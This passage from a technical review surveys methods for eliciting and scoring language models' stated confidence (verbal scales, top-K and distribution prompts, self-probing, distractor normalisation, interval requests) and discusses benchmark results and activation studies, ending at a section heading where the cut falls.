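A prompt can also ask the model for a phrase from a fixed list, and the researcher converts that phrase into a number. Two studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind use this method. In one of them, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase covers ten percentage points, so "Almost certain" means 90% to 100%, with a midpoint of 95%.

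A fixed, ordered list of confidence phrases avoids the ambiguity of free wording and seems to work about as well as numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with such a list and got an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they got 0.17 and 0.68. The two prompts differed in more than the scale, so the small gap doesn't show that words are better. Gemma used both ends of the list but leaned towards the confident end.

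Words are a coarse way to state confidence. "Almost certain" counts as 95% whether the model's chance of being right is 91% or 99.9%, a difference that matters to someone who wants to accept only the safest answers. Percentages allow finer distinctions, though models seldom make them.

### The K best guesses

An answer such as "B, 60%" doesn't show whether the remaining 40% belongs entirely to option A or is spread over several options. The top-K prompt, which Tian and colleagues introduced in the study that had ChatGPT list four guesses, asks the model to list the alternatives with a probability for each. The most probable guess counts as the answer. Writing out a plausible alternative is intended to lower the model's confidence in its first choice.

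This worked well on GPT-3.5. Xiong and colleagues found that it did better than their other four prompts on that model. Here are three of their datasets:

| Dataset | ECE, plain | ECE, top-K | AUROC, plain | AUROC, top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.613 |
| Professional law | 0.443 | 0.167 | 0.505 | 0.589 |
| Business ethics | 0.234 | 0.124 | 0.552 | 0.733 |

(For arithmetic and dates, the paper gives two different sets of top-K results. On GSM8K the ECE is 0.196 in one place and 0.398 in another. Both are far below the plain prompt's 0.66.)

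Although GPT-3.5's stated confidence became more reliable, its accuracy fell on four of the five datasets that Xiong and colleagues used for this comparison, including from 28% to 23% on GSM8K and from 47% to 33% on dates. This makes the method a poor choice if the user mainly wants correct answers. All the alternative prompts also helped GPT-4 less, as it was less overconfident to begin with.

Another problem is that the probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. The prompt doesn't limit their sum to 100%, so a model can give two mutually exclusive answers a combined probability of 110%. The number of guesses is also fixed in advance, even though some questions have two plausible answers and others have ten.

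### A distribution over all the answers

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tried to fix both problems. They prompt the model to list every possible answer and give the answers probabilities that sum to 1. For questions without listed options, the model also gives a probability to "None of the above", which covers any answer it didn't list. The model's answer is the one with the highest probability.

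They compared this with asking for a single percentage and with asking for two guesses, and let the model reason before replying each time. The multiple-choice questions came from two medical datasets (MedQA and the harder MedXpertQA) and the general exam set MMLU-Pro. The open questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, and from a set of clinical cases to diagnose. The table gives Brier scores. The last column shows the score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy, calculated here from the accuracies.

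| Questions | Model | One percentage | Two guesses | Distribution | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| | Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.232 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.226 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.204 |
| Open | Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 | 0.219 |
| | Qwen3-30B | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 | 0.246 |
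| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.245 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.221 |

The distribution gave the best results in every row. GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice fell from 0.263 with a single percentage to 0.136 with the distribution, and on open questions it fell from 0.277 to 0.100. Its AUROC on multiple choice rose from 0.648 to 0.760, so the gain didn't come only from lowering confidence overall. Accuracy hardly changed.

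The last column makes the result look less impressive for small models. When asked for a single percentage, every model did worse than if it had given the same number every time. When asked for a distribution, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 beat that constant on both kinds of question, but Qwen3-4B only matched it on multiple choice and did far worse on open questions. Qwen3-4B's AUROC on multiple choice rose only from 0.658 to 0.670, so the distribution mostly removed its gross overconfidence.

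Wang, Ma and Liu also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Without the "None of the above" option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, presumably because the model had to divide all the probability among the few answers it had generated. GPT-4.1's ECE rose less, from 0.100 to 0.126.

Removing the instruction to make the probabilities add up to 1 raised GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.136 to 0.223. When the researchers then divided each probability by the total, ECE fell to 0.109, below the 0.136 achieved with the instruction. The division was less successful on open questions, where ECE was 0.125 and AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.674. It helped mainly on the hardest datasets. Still, it is easy to do and arguably worth trying wherever the options are known in advance.

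Asking for a distribution fails when the model has no alternative answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics and science problems, Qwen3-4B did worse with a distribution than with a single percentage on all three measures, with accuracy of 67.0% against 73.4%, AUROC of 0.653 against 0.741, and a Brier score of 0.298 against 0.240. Wang, Ma and Liu's explanation is that a model works through a mathematics problem to one result, and uncertainty about a step doesn't give it a second answer to list. A distribution also takes more tokens than a percentage, which matters if someone wants confidence for every cell in a large table.

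### A range of probabilities

Some questions are uncertain because their wording is ambiguous. The answer to "Is Istanbul the largest city in Europe?" is yes if the whole city counts and no if only its European side counts. A model could know all the relevant facts and still have no good single percentage to give. If it says "Yes, 60%", the reader can't tell whether it is unsure about the populations or about what the question means.

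A prompt can instead ask for a lower and an upper probability. If the question has two readings with opposite answers, a model that is 95% sure of its facts could reply "Yes, between 5% and 95%", with one probability for each reading. If the question were clear but the model knew little about the cities, it could reply "between 55% and 65%". A probability range differs from a prediction interval, whose bounds are values of the quantity itself, such as a population.

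Replies that give confidence as a range are hard to score. "Between 5% and 95%" fits a right answer as well as a wrong one. Over many questions, someone could check whether the share of right answers lies between the average lower bound and the average upper bound, but a model that always gives "0% to 100%" would pass. Penalizing wide ranges would discourage that, but the outcomes don't show how wide an honest range should have been. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Wang, Ma and Liu tested this format. For most purposes, it is probably better to have the model list each reading of the question and give an answer and a single percentage for each, since those can be scored in the usual way.

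### How well newer models do

A more recent test is ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Bench*. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it uses the simplest format, an answer with a percentage. The 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so that developers can't train on them, and there are 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
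- precise arithmetic, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result
- looking up words from memory, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

The prompt explains the scale more fully than earlier ones did, defining 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. The last column again shows the score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, calculated here from the published accuracies.

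| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
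| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
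| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

(GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are one model with different amounts of reasoning.)

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time. Five models do worse than that. But the baseline suits a guesser who is right a quarter of the time, and these models are right more than half the time. The constant column is a fairer comparison, and twelve of the fifteen models beat it. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, misses the guessing baseline even though its percentages are informative. The constant also separates the two models at the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro owes more of its 0.103 to accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 owes more to knowing when it is wrong.

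Unlike the models of 2023, Claude Opus 4.6 gave percentages across the whole scale, and the higher they were, the more often it was right. It was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Anthropic's models improved with each release, from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 for Sonnet and from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 for Opus. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

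These scores call for caution. The benchmark mixes arithmetic that is easy for nearly all the models with facts that nobody could know, so a model can do well just by recognising the kind of question. The human tester was right on 88% of the arithmetic, 92% of the spatial questions, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those accuracies who always gave their accuracy on that kind of question as their confidence would score 0.157, compared with 0.224 if they always gave their overall average. This gain would disappear if the questions were of similar difficulty.

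The comparison with people is also weak. It used one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, and the four accuracies above average 66% rather than the 70.5% reported overall.

Models rated their answers to the unknowable questions as guesses, with 25% confidence, but the better models were unexpectedly right much more often than that. This suggests that the options hinted at the answer, or that general knowledge helped more than the question writer expected. Refusals also affected the scores, because the benchmark counts each one as a random guess at 25%. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of its replies. Across all models, most refusals were on the word questions, where models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

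None of these fifteen is now its developer's newest model, and a later result on a much harder task is less encouraging. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one, then spent almost three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87.

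The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Solving nine was remarkable, but the forecasts were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The order of the forecasts was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714, so someone with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems that had the highest forecasts. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems that it had put below 70%, 3 of the 17 in the seventies and 3 of the 8 in the eighties, and it failed on the only one at 90%.

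The study is better evidence about how models plan research than about the confidence they state with an answer, so it doesn't show that newer models have become worse at stating confidence. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, so they concern whether future work will succeed, not whether an answer it can look at is correct. The selection also makes overconfidence very likely, because a forecaster that picks the problems it is most confident about will tend to pick ones it overrates. In this study, the model also couldn't state a confidence below 50%.

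Smaller models still resemble those of 2023 in the confidence they give. In a study of how training changes stated confidence, Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the replies, and it clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

### What the stated number draws on

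A better prompt might improve a model's stated confidence if the model has useful information about its own errors, but there is less to draw out if the model only repeats the kind of thing people say about how sure they are.

Researchers can study this in open-weight models by looking at activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. Some properties correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers rises and falls with the property. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two such directions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

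1. They asked the model to solve problems, without mentioning confidence, and measured how often it got each one right over 50 attempts. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations, taken before the model began its answer, to predict that rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.
2. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve each problem, without solving it, and fitted another weighted sum to predict the stated figure.
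3. They measured the angle between the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about how likely it is to be right, but that its stated confidence reflects little of it. They call this a failure of "readout", not of knowledge. If they are right, a method that reads the internal signal could correct the stated confidence, and they use the signal to do this by adjusting the model's activations.

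The evidence for the strong version of this claim is mixed. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and many different weighted sums can predict the same thing, so two fitted directions can be far apart even if the properties are related. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions instead of single ones. The average angle was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets (79°). But when they instead computed each direction by subtracting the average activations of low cases from those of high cases, the similarity between the accuracy and stated confidence directions reached 0.26. The two signals therefore seem weakly connected.

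When Miao and Ungar asked for both a confidence and a solution in a single prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for higher confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asks for the confidence first, whereas Xiong and colleagues and ConfidenceBench ask for the answer first. The result may not carry over to that order, or to larger models.

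Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied a model's confidence in answers it had already given. They found that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer at the line break right after it, before reaching the point where it must state its confidence. When they copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer as it wrote its confidence had little effect, but up to 21% of the stated values changed when they blocked its attention to the line break, using a short prompt with few tokens in between.

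This judgement draws on more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71).

Models' behavior when they may decline to answer is further evidence that the number is informative. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6%, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first round, taken from token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. When the researchers directly changed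 the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%.

That confidence came from token probabilities, but the researchers also collected stated confidence by showing each model its earlier answer and asking for one of the ten phrases. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at predicting which answers were right. It still helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probabilities.

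The same study gives a reason to doubt that models contain much hidden information about their errors. Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than its token probabilities (0.62). Miao and Ungar found a much stronger signal, but they were predicting success rates on sets of problems that may vary widely in difficulty, which is easier than spotting individual errors among obscure facts. How well activations predict correctness probably depends on the questions.

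The rival view is that stated confidence is mainly imitation. Xiong and colleagues suggested this because the round, high numbers resemble how people talk about confidence, and people often exaggerate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models have learned how people express confidence without learning how often those people are right. Suggestions in the prompt can also change the number. To find their confidence direction, Miao and Ungar added notes that could move a model's confidence on the same question from below 25% to above 75%.

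Imitation explains well which numbers models choose, but it doesn't explain well why the percentages of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, follow their errors so closely. The experiments on activations don't rule out imitation, because the judgement that Gemma stores after its answer could be an estimate of how sure a person would sound. Such an estimate would often be right, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. A better test would use questions that people find easy and a model finds hard. A model that only imitates should be confidently wrong on those, while one that judges its own answers should give a lower percentage.

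## Self-probing, or judging a proposed answer in a separate session

Self-probing asks a model how confident it is in a proposed answer, using a second session that has no record of the one that produced the answer. When a model instead states its confidence in the same reply as its answer, it has already committed to that answer.

Xiong and colleagues took the idea from people, who often find it easier to spot errors in someone else's answer than in their own because they get stuck in one line of thinking. Their procedure has three steps:

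1. Ask the question in one session and take the answer.
2. Open a new session and enter the question again, with the answer below it under the label "Possible Answer".
3. Ask how likely that answer is to be correct, and have the model write some brief reasoning followed by a number.

The prompt adds that the number must be the probability of the answer shown, "not the one you think correct". This matters when the model disagrees with that answer. Suppose the answer shown for the earlier robe question is 4 bolts of fibre, but the model works out in the second session that it should be 3. If the model writes "95%" to mean its confidence in 3, the scorer will record 95% confidence in 4, which is wrong.

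Self-probing beat the plain prompt more consistently than any other prompt did on GPT-4, but the top-K prompt did best on GPT-3.5. Xiong and colleagues show the self-probing results only in a bar chart, so the size of the gain is hard to determine. Discrimination was weak with every prompt, and they describe it as close to guessing. For practical use they recommend top-K, which did about as well as self-probing on GPT-4 and needs one request instead of two.

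Self-probing differs from the plain prompt in two ways: it uses a new session, and it asks for reasoning, which the plain prompt forbids. Either change could explain the gain on GPT-4. Separating their effects would require testing each change alone, with one prompt that uses a new session without reasoning and another that asks for reasoning about a finished answer in the original session. The chain-of-thought prompt doesn't replace the second test, because the model reasons before it answers, which can change the answer as well as the confidence.

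In a later test on GPT-3.5, self-probing usually made calibration worse. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, used the same method on two sets of factual questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. Compared with the plain prompt, self-probing raised the ECE from 0.277 to 0.365 on WebQSP and from 0.388 to 0.485 on CWQ. They also tried it with four systems that look up relevant facts in a database and add them to the prompt, and self-probing had the worse ECE in six of those eight comparisons. Self-probing also used about twice as many input tokens.

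The type of question may explain some of this. In a second session, a model can redo a calculation or check an argument, but it has no more facts than it had in the first. If it gets wrong who someone's brother is, it will probably get it wrong again.

### Own answers and users' answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the effect of a new session when the model gives its confidence without writing out any reasoning first. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In one version of their prompt, the answer appears in the model's turn, and the user then asks how confident it is that "your answer" is correct. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer, and asks about "the answer". The second version is what the model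 would see in a new session.

They used six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the six models:

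| Confidence given as | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer | Difference | Brier, own | Brier, user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Words | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The models were more confident in the same answers when those answers appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that models judged their own answers less well than answers people had written, but that comparison used different answers.

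The result is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users. If that tendency had dominated, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, the difference in ECE was 0.347 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B. The direction was the same on three other sets of questions: arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and MMLU without the listed options. On GSM8K, though, the difference was at most 0.020 for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5.2 showed the bias on MMLU too, with differences in ECE of 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113 for the three kinds of confidence.

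The models rated all four options for each question, not only the one they would have chosen, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Exactly one in four of the rated answers was right, so any average confidence above 25% counts as overconfidence. To get ratings of a model's "own" answers, the researchers wrote each option into the model's turn.

This makes the ECEs much higher than they would be for chosen answers alone. It also means that a model that gave 25% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Only one of the six average Brier scores in the table, the one for words with the user's answer, is better than that, and only slightly.

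The design may also exaggerate the bias. These models got between 58% and 83% of the MMLU questions right when they picked their own answers. An answer in a model's own turn is normally one that it picked, so some extra confidence in it is reasonable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model treats such an answer as one it would have given only if it were confident. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose the answers, and three quarters of them were wrong. Moving the answer into the user's message might lower confidence by less than it did in the experiment if the model really gave that answer. If the model was already underconfident, lowering its confidence would make calibration worse.

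Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is also unclear how much the change helps to identify errors. When they plotted each answer's confidence in one version against its confidence in the other, right and wrong answers were mostly mixed together. One group of wrong answers stood out, with confidence close to 0% when they came from the user and up to 60% when they seemed to come from the model.

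Still, the study supports part of the original rationale for self-probing. Hiding where an answer came from lowers a model's confidence in it, even when the model writes no reasoning. Anyone who already asks about confidence in a second request can hide the source without an extra request, by putting the answer in the user's message and calling it "the answer".

### Comparing rival answers

Because the models rated all four options separately, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could also add up the ratings. The options exclude one another, so the total should be 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, depending on the kind of confidence, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Self-probing with a single answer can't reveal this problem, because a model that gives one answer 80% might also give 80% to a rival answer.

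Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use these totals to correct the model's confidence. They think a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is shown. It might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Dividing each by the total of 120% gives 50%.

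Their method works for questions without listed options because the model generates the rival answers itself:

1. The model answers the question and produces a set of alternatives, such as other birth years.
2. It rates the answer and each alternative in separate requests.
3. A small second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, gives each alternative two weights.
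4. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the weighted total.

Write c₀ for the confidence in the original answer and c for the confidence in an alternative:

adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + sum of c × uniqueness × contradiction)

The uniqueness weight prevents double counting. If two alternatives mean the same thing, each counts half. The contradiction weight is close to 0 for an alternative compatible with the original answer. Suppose the list contains "born in 1990" and "born in the year 1990", each rated 60%, and "born in the eighties", rated 70%. The first two count for 30% each and the third for nothing, so the total is again 120% and the adjusted confidence in 1980 is still 50%. If the total is below 100%, the formula does not change the confidence, because the list may not contain the right answer.

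Wang and Stengel-Eskin justify the division by assuming that a model's stated confidence is its underlying confidence multiplied by a factor that is about the same for all answers to one question, since those answers draw on the same knowledge. The underlying confidences add up to 1, so the stated ones add up to the factor. If a model inflates only its confidence in its top answer, the total will be too small to fully correct that inflation.

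Because the divisor differs between questions, the adjustment can change AUROC as well as calibration. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, so the method should lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

The main results support this. For each question, the table compares P(True) for the answer alone with the adjusted P(True). Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask the model whether the answer is correct and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), so only these two replies count. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

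| Questions | Model | ECE, alone | ECE, adjusted | AUROC, alone | AUROC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.817 | 0.853 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.845 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.702 | 0.791 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.644 | 0.729 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.617 | 0.662 |

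Both measures improved for every model. The gains require roughly ten ratings per question instead of one, and they depend on the weights. Without the weights, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.358 and its AUROC 0.778, both worse than with no adjustment. The unweighted method treats two wordings of the same answer as competing answers, so a model that is rightly sure of an answer loses confidence if it has worded that answer in several ways.

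The same approach works for longer texts. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had two models write short biographies, then split them into individual claims and rated each claim against alternatives. The ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.191 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.527 to 0.123 for Gemma-3-4B. AUROC rose by about 0.05 for both.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue against showing the model all the candidates at once and asking for a probability for each, though this takes fewer requests. A model that sees the whole list can make its percentages add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency they want to measure. They compared the two approaches on SimpleQA with written percentages. In one, the model listed ten guesses with a probability for each. In the other, it rated each of those guesses in a separate request, and the researchers adjusted the result as above.

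Separate ratings were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.213 against 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.208 against 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Discrimination was poor either way, with AUROC falling from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and rising from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini. The much higher AUROCs in the table came from token probabilities, which also helped find the alternatives.

Wang, Ma and Liu's distribution prompt also puts all the answers in one reply, but it improved both calibration and discrimination for GPT-4.1. It let the model reason first and, on multiple-choice questions, gave it the full list of options. A joint rating may work well when the model is given the options but badly when it has to think of them.

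Rating alternatives can also show that the model rates another answer higher than the one it is most likely to write. Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin take this as a reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, and their full method, DINCO, averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement among several sampled answers.

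### Confident errors that remain

A lower ECE doesn't guarantee that a second session makes confidence safer to act on. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, compared four ways of asking with a score designed for users who can decline to use an answer. They imagine a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and declining scores 0. For a cautious user with t = 0.9, a wrong answer therefore costs 9 points. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of an answer with confidence s:

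- s if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

Higher BAS scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.90, while a wrong one scores −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. ECE, by contrast, hardly distinguishes between those two errors. Like the Brier score, BAS is a proper scoring rule.

The four methods were a plain prompt for an answer and a confidence, a two-step version that asks for the confidence afterwards (which Wu and colleagues call self-reflection), three guesses with a probability for each, and three guesses followed by self-reflection. These are the scores on SimpleQA:

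| Model | Plain | Self-reflection | Three guesses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Self-reflection lowered the ECE of all five models. Its effect on BAS was large for GPT-4o mini and Llama, negligible for Phi-4 and GPT-oss, and slightly negative for Grok. A model can improve its ECE by becoming somewhat less confident in most of its answers, but a few wrong answers with confidence close to 100% can keep its BAS low.

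Asking for three guesses worked better than self-reflection for every model, and it needs only one request. Adding self-reflection to the three guesses made every score worse, perhaps because judging one answer again undoes the benefit of considering the others. Neither method much changed accuracy or how well the confidence ranked the answers.

All twenty scores are negative. A model that always stated 0% would score zero, so on these questions a user would have done better on average to ignore the models than to rely on their confidence. The negative scores reflect the difficulty of SimpleQA as much as the methods, since with the plain prompt these five models answered only 9% to 20% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues tested the four methods only on this dataset, where a second session again has nothing to work out.

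### Probing a numerical estimate

Self-probing needs no changes for a numerical question with one exact answer, such as 952 − 55, because the model can check the proposed answer in the second session by redoing the subtraction.

For a numerical estimate, "correct" can mean exactly right or close enough. Suppose a model in the first session answers "What is the area of Iceland in square kilometres?" with "100,000". The true figure is about 103,000, and published figures differ slightly. Asked in the second session how likely this answer is to be correct, two models with the same beliefs about Iceland could give very different probabilities. One might give 2%, because an exact match is almost impossible, and the other might give 95%, because the estimate is close.

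The question in the second session should therefore include a tolerance, preferably written out as bounds. "Within 5%" is slightly ambiguous. If the estimate were 100,000 square kilometres and the true area were 105,200, the error would be 4.9% of the true area but 5.2% of the estimate. "How likely is it that the area of Iceland is between 95,000 and 105,000 square kilometres?" is unambiguous. A reply of 75% can then go into the same calibration check as an answer of "B, 75%".

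This wording also removes the original estimate from the prompt, although the middle of the range still hints at it. By Wang and Stengel-Eskin's argument, a model that knows little about Iceland may accept the range just because someone proposed it. Their adjustment carries over to numbers quite naturally, since ranges that don't overlap are rivals by definition and need no second model to weigh them. Suppose separate sessions rate five ranges that together cover every possible area (the replies are invented):

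| Area of Iceland (km²) | Stated probability | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 90,000 to 95,000 | 25% | 16% |
| 95,000 to 105,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 105,000 to 110,000 | 35% | 22% |
| Above 110,000 | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 160% | 100% |

The adjusted confidence in the original range is 80/160, or 50%. But the result depends on how finely the questioner divides the alternatives. If the model gives at least 10% to any range it sees, splitting the top and bottom ranges in two adds 20 points to the total and lowers the 50% to 44%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. It is therefore best to fix the ranges in advance and use the same scheme for every row of a table. None of the self-probing studies above tested estimates with a tolerance, so it is unknown whether the adjustment would help as much as it did with trivia.

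A second session can also be used to check a range from the first. Suppose the model gives 95,000 to 110,000 as its 90% interval, and in a second session it is asked how likely the area is to lie between those bounds. If it answers 70%, it has given two different probabilities for the same claim. One such difference doesn't show which probability is wrong, but checking how often the intervals contain the true value over many questions does.

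## Asking for intervals around numerical answers

When a prompt asks for a 90% interval instead of a percentage, the questioner sets the probability and the model chooses only the bounds.

Asking for intervals at a fixed level avoids the bunching of percentages, because every reply has the same nominal level, and coverage can be calculated without bins. But the task is harder in that the model has to turn a probability into a distance. A single reply also doesn't show whether the "90%" affected the interval, so checking this requires asking for several levels and comparing the replies.

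Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, prefer to set the confidence level in the prompt because developers train models to follow instructions, not to introspect. This reasoning seems only half right, since a model still needs some sense of how much it knows to decide how wide to make the interval.

### Bounds, quantiles and whole distributions

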